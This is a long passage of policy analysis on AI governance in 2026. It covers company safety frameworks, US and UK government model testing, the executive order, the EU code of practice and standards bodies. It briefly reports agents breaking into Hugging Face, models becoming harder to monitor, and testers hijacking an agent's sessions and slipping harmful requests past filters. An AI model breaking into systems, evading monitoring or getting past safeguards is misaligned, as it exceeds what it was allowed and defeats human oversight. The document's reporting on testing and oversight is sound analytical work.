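By the summer of 2026 the major developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but some had weakened their promises. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) with publishing more detail as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. It also judged that the frameworks "have weak teeth", partly because some lack independent audits and clear decision-makers. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

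*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, quotes a passage from Anthropic's revised framework in which the company promises to delay development if necessary to contain catastrophic risk, but only while it believes it has "a significant lead". The Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exception for a company in a close race. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets signatories change their approach if they explain why, and it did announce that it was replacing some hard commitments with ones it considered more realistic. According to *Silent Revision*, though, the announcement described the removed commitments as a group and didn't mention that one of them was to delete model weights.

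In another case, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and classified it as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards to keep the model from acting against OpenAI's intentions. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. When a company writes its own rules, it can usually interpret them in a way that shows it complied.

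### Whether promises delay law or draft it

Critics say voluntary commitments delay legislation, and Wang and colleagues warn that they can create an illusion of significant action. Congress has not turned the White House commitments into law. In Britain, Peter Kyle said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests, but the government postponed its plans to regulate AI after he became the responsible minister.

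It is hard to show that the promises caused either delay. The Biden administration issued its executive order 14 weeks after the first companies signed, so the commitments did not stop it from imposing a duty. That duty ended because voters elected a different president. Britain reportedly delayed because it wanted to align with the Trump administration's hands-off approach. Congress might have acted sooner if companies had promised nothing, but it has also been slow to pass laws on many technology issues where companies made no such promises.

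Defenders reply that voluntary commitments are a quick way to try out policies before legislating, an argument several people made to Transformer for its article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. There is better evidence for this argument, at least for the Seoul frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to give regulators a safety framework, and that California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one. The California law also allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework. Companies' documents thus became the starting point for binding rules in the EU and California, but not for the US federal government.

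This gives companies considerable influence over the law, because they write the text that regulators enforce. It also gives them a reason to leave out detail, since a vague framework is harder to violate. Stelling and colleagues say it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. *Silent Revision* records a loss of detail consistent with this incentive. An earlier Anthropic policy described the security audits the company expected, including sampling of its controls and periodic attacks by expert red-teamers. The later compliance framework says only that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

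## Government testing before release in the United States and Britain

Outsiders could judge the voluntary commitments only from what companies chose to publish. Under a testing agreement, government specialists examine a model for themselves, often before its public release. CAISI does this in the United States and UK AISI in Britain, but both need the developer's consent.

### How a test works

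The developer and the testing body agree on the terms of access, and the developer lets the testers use a new model when it is close to release. Developers frequently supply a version with reduced or no safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to. A model with its usual safeguards refuses many dangerous requests, so testing it would mostly measure those refusals. Testing the version with fewer safeguards shows how much help an attacker could get after bypassing them.

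Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where officials can use secrets they could not send to a company. For example, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Gold in the CNN report *‘It feels like early COVID’* that only the government can adequately measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it.

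The testers then give their findings to the company, which decides what to do with them. It can fix a weakness, describe it in the model's published system card (another name for a model card), or release the model unchanged. Testing may continue after the release.

The agreements don't require companies to submit models, set no standard that a model must meet, and give testers no power to delay a release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to listen to CAISI. A tester can embarrass a company by publishing a bad result, but only if the tester's own government allows it.

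### The American testers up to May 2026

The US AI Safety Institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart on suggestions for making the models safer.

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI, dropping "safety" from its name, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported. FedScoop judged that its main job stayed much the same. Under its current mission statement, on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, it is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological threats and chemical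 weapons. It must also check foreign models for back doors and protect American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said officials had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, but did not list the terms that had changed. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. That figure does not measure how many problems the testers found or how many the companies fixed.

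Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. A month earlier, Anthropic had said its new Mythos model was too good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities to release publicly.

CAISI was losing influence. In April the White House had removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. CAISI deleted the May announcement from its website a few days after publishing it. Sources told Gold that the White House had asked for this because the announcement would conflict with a planned executive order. Officials also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and not to attend meetings with other agencies.

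### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump had planned to sign the order on May 21, but the White House postponed the signing over concerns that the text could hurt American competitiveness. According to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Taft, the draft gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, and the version he signed on June 2 cut this to 30. The shorter period suits developers, but Trump had his own reasons to prefer it because he wanted to stay ahead of China.

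The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA led the work. The Commerce Department had only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

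| Decision | Who makes it under the order |
|---|---|
| Whether to show the government a model under development | The developer |
| Whether the model is a "covered frontier model" | The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials |
| How long the government has the model before outside partners do | The developer, up to 30 days |
| Which "trusted partners" get early access | The developer and the government together |
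| Whether and when to release the model | The developer |

The order counts the 30 days back from the day the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners, who can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. A developer that wanted its partners to have a model on October 1 could give the government access from September 1. The public release might follow weeks later, and the order sets no date for it. Some news reports mistakenly described the 30 days as a period before public release.

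The classified test measures only hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements. The threshold is also secret, and officials share it with developers only as they see fit, so a company may have to ask the government whether its model is covered.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have required either without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* quotes a White House spokeswoman defending the order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry". The order also creates no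 right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not rely on it to sue if officials mishandled a confidential model.

### GPT-5.6

The government soon got more than the order gave it. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, but that day it released the model only to a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. In a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said the company had made it at the government's request. OpenAI complied, though RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that it objected to this kind of government access becoming "the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

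No testing agreement or executive order gave officials the power to insist. But two weeks before OpenAI's limited release, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, so OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a developer that displeased the government. The left-leaning Center for American Progress concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only and that the administration now runs a de facto licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, had reached the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's announcement.

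The timing makes this reading plausible but doesn't prove that OpenAI complied out of fear. It may also have agreed with some of the government's concerns, or wanted goodwill. Either way, the company had to wait without a published standard to meet or a deadline for the government's answer. The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with public disclosure and court review.

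### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Their comments may have influenced the rules, but outsiders cannot compare the draft with the final version to check. On August 4 the White House went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Even the largest developers had not seen its details before that meeting, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

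The White House did not plan to publish its AI vetting framework. The order makes the hacking test secret but does not classify the framework, and observers had expected to see it. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Axios expected the document to cover confidentiality, security and intellectual property while the government has a model. In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported one leaked detail, an exemption for cheaper models whose weights anyone can download.

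Critics objected for different reasons. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’*). The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the public wouldn't know the criteria or the reasoning behind any result. Smaller developers had a commercial objection, because a company that knows the rules can plan a release around them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported the warning that officials might be quietly choosing who gets a head start. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, noted that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

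These complaints fit Stigler's account of regulatory capture. The reported exemption weakens the comparison, since developers of cheaper open models would avoid the review. A small company with an expensive closed model would be worse off, because it would have to decide whether to join a programme whose terms it hadn't read.

Secrecy also makes the framework harder to enforce informally. When Google was late with its safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, campaigners and reporters could compare its conduct with published promises. If a company breaks the unpublished framework, or officials apply it more strictly to one developer than to another, outsiders have no text to compare the conduct with.

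On September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House had still not published the framework. By then, a coalition of groups from the left and right had asked for its release. The framework was still secret on October 13, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI ...* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration later declined to hand over key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

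### Who controls the testers

In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the executive order into effect, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. By November, CAISI had still not resumed publishing them and had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Burns's successor had resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

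On September 29, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page presents as a better description of the technology's promise. CAISI's name changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told ABC News that political appointees could soften or suppress findings. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the testers more attention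 and money. This view has some force, because CAISI had little say in the summer's decisions as part of NIST, but testers who report to the White House will find it harder to contradict it in public.

Much of the industry thought CAISI should be the government's main contact for testing, according to Gold, while some officials preferred the NSA. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. In November CAISI's annual allocation was still $10 million, and the White House was taking over its management. The companies had let CAISI examine their most valuable products, but this gave them little say over who ran it or what it could publish.

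### Britain's institute

UK AISI has far more resources than CAISI. Transformer puts its funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times, while ABC News gives a budget ratio of about eight to one. The funding ratios differ mostly because Transformer adds half of a two-year $10 million loan to CAISI's regular allocation.

The British institute's work is also easier to see. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable, a related model released to the public, each list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This may exaggerate the difference in skill, since CAISI might have reported problems that the companies could not disclose. UK AISI also reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its testers had found ways past the safeguards of every system they had examined, but that the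 time required had grown from minutes to hours between two models released six months apart.

British officials seem to make more use of their testers. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulation elsewhere in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. But UK AISI cannot require a developer to submit a model. At the Bletchley Park summit, leading developers agreed in principle to let it test models before release. Five months later, in April 2024, Politico reported that most had not yet given it that access. Google gave it Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public release.

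A law could have closed this gap. In July 2024 the new British government promised legislation on the most powerful models, and ministers said it would make the voluntary testing agreements binding. They then postponed the bill, and in the summer of 2026 UK AISI still had no direct regulatory powers.

Britain also depends on decisions in Washington, because most of the models it wants to test are American. The June order lets developers and the US government choose the trusted partners that receive a model early. In August it was unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner, and the British government did not answer Axios's questions about this. If the framework excludes foreign governments, UK AISI could lose early access to a model even when the developer is willing to provide it.

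### What testing has changed

The best-documented changes from government testing are fixes to security flaws and safeguards. In September 2025, OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and acts for its user. OpenAI's engineers had at first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws. CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI, and could then take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. It also said UK AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

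Anthropic published a similar account that month. It had let both institutes attack early versions of the filters that stop its models from helping with weapons. The testers disguised harmful requests in a way the filters missed, and Anthropic redesigned part of the system to defend against the whole class of attack.

In both cases, government testers appear to have led the company to change its product. The evidence comes from the companies, which had an interest in showing that cooperation worked, but the technical detail makes their accounts believable. The companies also had good reason to make the changes, since an agent that strangers can hijack is bad for business. Neither account describes a tester persuading a company to give up a release it wanted.

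The one clear delay, to the release of GPT-5.6, came from a government request, and CAISI was only peripherally involved, according to Transformer. CAISI also seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the export controls took it offline, but the testing apparently had little effect on the decision.

### Competence or official cover

Supporters of voluntary testing think it teaches governments how to regulate. Officials who have examined dozens of models know which tests work, what access they need and how companies respond to bad news. CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, including, according to Transformer, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Companies subsidize the testing, in the sense Hall and Deardorff described, by providing models and engineers' time.

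The opposing worry is that testing gives a company the appearance of official approval without making anyone responsible for it. A developer can announce that government experts examined its model, and customers may assume it passed, although the agreement contains no pass mark. The government can point to the testing programme when people ask what it is doing about AI. If the model later causes harm, the testers can correctly say they never approved it.

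The British record gives more support to the first view. UK AISI's findings appear in system cards, where customers and rival researchers can read them, and other parts of the government use its expertise. In the United States, the second worry became more serious once CAISI stopped publishing. Its testers presumably kept learning, but the public could no longer tell what they had found or whether a company had acted on it. The testers' competence also didn't guarantee them influence. In June, senior officials made the main decisions largely without them.

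The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. A draft of another bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for CAISI and have it license independent auditors. Frontier developers would have to hire one of these auditors but would not have to follow its recommendations.

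## The European code of practice and the work of standards bodies

American and British testers need a developer's consent to test its models. In the European Union, AI companies helped write a code of practice for a law that carries large fines. The regulator that enforces the law can demand access to a model and, in an extreme case, order it off the market.

### A voluntary code for compulsory duties

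The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Since August 2, 2025, companies that offer *general-purpose AI models* (models that can perform many different tasks) in the EU have had to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train them.

Developers of the most advanced models have further duties because these models may pose *systemic risks*, or risks of large-scale harm. Article 55 of the Act requires them to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order.

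Article 55 is short and leaves out detail. For example, it requires tests that reflect "the state of the art" but does not describe them. The code of practice, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025, supplies much of the missing detail in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company can decline to sign the code or withdraw later, but its duties under the Act remain. Signing gives the company a recognised way to show that it complies, but *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

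According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses on whether companies that sign the code keep to it. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way and may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. One way to show compliance is to compare its own measures with the code's, so even a company that rejects the code may end up using it as a benchmark.

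Developers had a strong reason to help with the drafting. Article 56 of the Act made the threat of regulation unusually definite by allowing the Commission to write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August 2, 2025. The duties were already law, so a developer that stayed away would have left the details to others.

### How the experts drafted it

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting in four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce systemic risk. Nearly 1,000 people, including developers, academics and representatives of civil-society groups, attended the online opening meeting on September 30, 2024.

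An initial consultation brought 427 submissions. The experts published a first draft in November and received 354 written responses, then a second in December and received 336, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The third draft followed in March 2025. The Act had set a deadline of May 2 for the final code, which came out ten weeks late.

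Model developers could join the working groups like everyone else, but they also had their own workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. The European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) explains that the workshops followed Chatham House rules, which let participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, promised the other participants high-level minutes.

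Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in spring 2025 that the workshops gave the largest developers privileged access. IAPP's *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, however, had argued that developers deserved a more prominent role because they understood the technology, and that the chairs were too academic a group. The Commission justified the workshops by saying that the code was mainly for developers.

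With the third draft, the chairs responded to the imbalance by announcing plans for extra workshops with civil-society groups and with companies that build products on other firms' models (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025). But only one round of drafting was left by then, and developers had been meeting the chairs since October.

### What changed between the drafts

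The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) was more demanding than the final safety chapter on several points, but much vaguer.

| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Final code, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Enough independent expert testing before every deployment of a model with systemic risk | Independent outside evaluators, unless the model is comparably safe to an existing one or the company cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts |
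| Publication | Safety frameworks and reports, with sensitive parts removed | Summaries of both, when publication is needed to reduce risks, with an exemption for comparably safe models |
| Named systemic risks | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |

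The final code's exceptions could excuse many models from outside evaluation, since a developer can often argue that a new release is no riskier than the last. When outside evaluation is required, though, the code is more specific than the first draft was. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator* (2025) lists what evaluators should receive, including the model's internal activations, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators' poor access to models had been one of the main limits on outside testing.

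The changes to publication reduce the public's access to information more than the regulator's. Developers must still give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it. They must also assess the framework at least once a year and record how and why they change it. These requirements would make it harder for a developer to weaken a promise without the regulator noticing, but outsiders might still see only a summary.

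It is hard to establish who obtained each change, partly because the workshops were confidential. Technology trade associations had opposed compulsory outside assessment, and the exceptions gave them part of what they wanted. But in the first draft the chairs had already asked when outside assessment might be "counterproductive or unnecessary" and how to allow for a shortage of good evaluators. They had also asked whether publishing some information could increase risk, and how much work publication would create. The final exceptions closely match these questions, so the chairs might have added them without any pressure from companies.

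The shorter risk list caused a more public argument. In March 2025, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that the third draft made it optional to assess some risks to fundamental rights. The final code partly addresses this objection. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that, besides the four risks that always need attention, companies must consider a wider set that includes risks to fundamental rights and public health. A developer must therefore consider discrimination but has more freedom to conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

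Developers influenced the code most clearly before drafting began, by writing safety frameworks of the kind that became its central requirement. The chairs listed the Seoul commitments among the sources for the first draft. The code is stricter than those commitments because it requires a company to complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market and to report its measures to the AI Office.

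In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs of the safety chapter defended the result as the best framework of its kind in the world, but acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. They were more critical of the Commission's preparations. The chairs said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but that hundreds of models could cross the computing threshold within a few years. They also wanted the AI Office to expand its safety unit to 100 people and recruit as aggressively as UK AISI, which had hired experts from the leading developers.

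### Who signed, and what happened to Meta

Kroet (2025) reported on August 1, 2025, that 26 companies were among the first signatories to the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. Anthropic had said the code reflected principles it had long supported. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

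Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter because it considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). It must show in another way that it meets its duties in those two areas.

Meta refused to sign any of it. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). He had a point about at least one measure, outside evaluation, because Article 55 requires developers to test their models but doesn't mention outside evaluators. The Commission could reply that outside evaluation is part of the state of the art, and that a company that disagrees can prove its compliance another way.

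The US administration also objected, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Meta refused to sign, so the accusation overstates the Commission's power, but signing did have clear advantages. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

Meta faced no penalty for refusing to sign, because the code is voluntary. But it gave up the simpler route to showing compliance and a signatory's place in the taskforce where the AI Office and signatories discuss how to apply the code. It is unclear whether Meta has faced closer scrutiny. In August 2026, reporters asked Meta and four signatories whether the Commission had sent them requests for information, and none immediately replied.

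Meta also published a fuller safety framework as legal deadlines approached, even though it had refused to sign the code. The duties in the Act probably mattered more than the signature, though California's new law was creating similar pressure.

### The AI Office's powers

For the first year, companies had duties but the Commission could not enforce them. It promised to work with signatories that had not fully carried out the code and to treat them as acting in good faith. Enforcement began on August 2, 2026.

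The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can now investigate in several steps:

- It can ask for documents and other information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must state its legal basis and deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that this can include access to source code.
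- It can require a developer to correct a breach or reduce a risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.
- It can fine the developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The percentage becomes the higher limit once a company's turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If it saw even a 5 percent chance of that fine, the expected penalty would be €30 million, enough to justify the $20 million testing delay in the earlier example. A first breach would probably bring a much smaller fine, but breaking the White House and Seoul promises carried no legal penalty.

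The Commission also has ways to find breaches that developers don't report. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which the code's chairs had asked for a year earlier, and another for companies that build on general-purpose models. A panel of 60 independent scientists supports the AI Office and can ask the Commission to request information from a developer.

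Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent the first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect. The Commission had a pressing reason to ask, because OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July and Anthropic's models had also been involved in security incidents.

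The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they prevented humans or AI from stealing those models. The Commission also asked what access outside evaluators received and how developers monitored models after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright. Some leading developers received no safety request because, Virkkunen said, the Commission had already been in close contact with them. An advisory relationship can thus spare a company a formal inquiry, which may be efficient but leaves less of a record.

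On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it was time for developers "to get their house in order". According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

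These are questions, and no public fine or recall had followed by late November. The Future Society and other groups wrote to EU leaders that month, urging the Commission to use its remaining powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they also warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers report about themselves, and wanted the EU to become able to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has far greater legal powers than CAISI, but it needs technical staff to use them well.

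### How a technical standard gets written

The chairs described the first draft of the code as a bridge until the EU adopts *harmonised standards* for general-purpose models. A technical standard turns a broad requirement, such as managing risk, into a method engineers can follow and auditors can check. Europe already relies on standards for products such as toys and medical devices, and the AI Act takes the same approach.

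Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, write most European standards and have a joint committee for AI. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. A company that wants to influence a standard usually joins a national committee, which can nominate one of the company's employees to the European group writing the draft. The group tries to reach consensus. National bodies then collect comments and vote, with larger countries' votes carrying more weight.

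The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also works through national bodies, but each has one vote. The committee drafting a standard first seeks consensus, which ISO defines as the absence of sustained opposition on important issues from any important part of the interests concerned. This does not require unanimity, but a determined participant can delay a clause for months. At the main ballot, the draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

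NIST reaches agreement differently because it is a government agency. It circulates drafts, holds workshops and invites public comments, and its own staff decide the final text. Anyone can comment without joining a committee or paying a fee, but NIST has no duty to accept the comment. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is voluntary.

Money influences who takes part in the committees. The standards bodies generally don't pay the experts who write the drafts, so employers cover their salaries and travel. Some national bodies also charge for membership. A large developer can assign several people to this work for years, while a small charity may struggle to send one person to a single meeting. The EU funds a few organisations to represent consumers, workers and small businesses. They can comment on European standards but can't vote on them.

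Regular attendance matters because participants gain influence by shaping the wording. Suppose a draft requires "independent testing" of an AI system, and one participant proposes "testing by people who did not develop the system" instead. This sounds similar but would let a company use its own staff. If nobody objects, the change may survive every later stage, since the national bodies that vote at the end see hundreds of clauses and have little time for each. Hall and Deardorff's idea of a subsidy also applies here, because a participant who brings a finished paragraph saves the others the work of writing one.

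Experts from rival companies may notice such a change, but rivals often share an interest in cheaper compliance. When they do, a committee needs someone from outside the industry to object.

### From a standard to a legal duty

A company may adopt a standard voluntarily to reassure buyers. Anthropic, for example, obtained certification in January 2025 under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The certificate covers the company's management system and does not show that a particular model is safe.

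Lawmakers can give a standard more force by referring to it in legislation. A Texas law passed in 2025 offers a defence to some companies that discover their own violations and substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI. The guidance is still voluntary, but ignoring it can now leave a company without that defence in court.

The EU has a more systematic procedure. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard that covers particular legal requirements. Once they adopt it, the Commission checks it and can publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities must presume it meets the requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it must then prove that the method is good enough. Most companies prefer the standard, so a voluntary document written largely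 by industry experts becomes nearly compulsory.

The code of practice works in a similar way, but independent experts appointed by the Commission had the final say over its text. In a standards committee, company employees can draft the text themselves. If harmonised standards eventually replace the code, developers could gain more control over the wording than they had in the workshops with the chairs.

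### Late standards and postponed rules

In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people for credit. The deadline was the end of April 2025, more than a year before the high-risk rules were due to apply, and the committees missed it. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work, including small drafting groups for the most delayed standards and the option of skipping the final vote on drafts that had already passed an earlier one. These measures saved time but reduced the discussion that gives a standard its legitimacy.

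In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year pause on the Act's main obligations for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The Commission publicly rejected any pause, but four months later it proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of a wider package to simplify digital law and make Europe more competitive. It gave the missing standards and some member states' slowness to appoint authorities as reasons.

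The amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, became law in the summer of 2026, shortly before the original deadline.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Commission enforcement against general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

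Supporters of the delay argued, reasonably, that without standards a small company might have paid lawyers and auditors to guess what the law required, then paid again when the standards arrived. Critics replied that people who lost a job or a loan because of a faulty system would have to wait longer for protection. They also worried that the delay would reward the companies that had prepared least.

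The postponement shows a weakness in relying on committees to fill in the details of a law. If the rules cannot apply until the standards are ready, slow progress in a committee can delay the whole law, and companies that dislike the law have less reason to hurry. There is little evidence that companies deliberately slowed the AI standards. The subject was new, the Commission had asked for a lot in two years, and volunteers with other jobs did much of the work. Even so, companies that wanted more time got it, and those that had spent money to be ready by August 2026 could not hold the EU to that date.

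Arguments for speed and competitiveness did not prevail on every issue. The Omnibus added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material, which took effect on December 2, 2026. The companies asked for a pause on the rules for general-purpose models but did not get one, although the US administration disliked those rules too. The Commission sent frontier developers its first demands for information more than 15 months before the rules on AI in hiring will apply.

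## California's AI safety law and the fight to override it

California offers better evidence of a developer's influence than the confidential workshops behind the European code. Anthropic sent the state legislature written requests in July 2024, and fourteen months later the legislature passed a law that matches many of them.

### SB 1047 and Anthropic's letter

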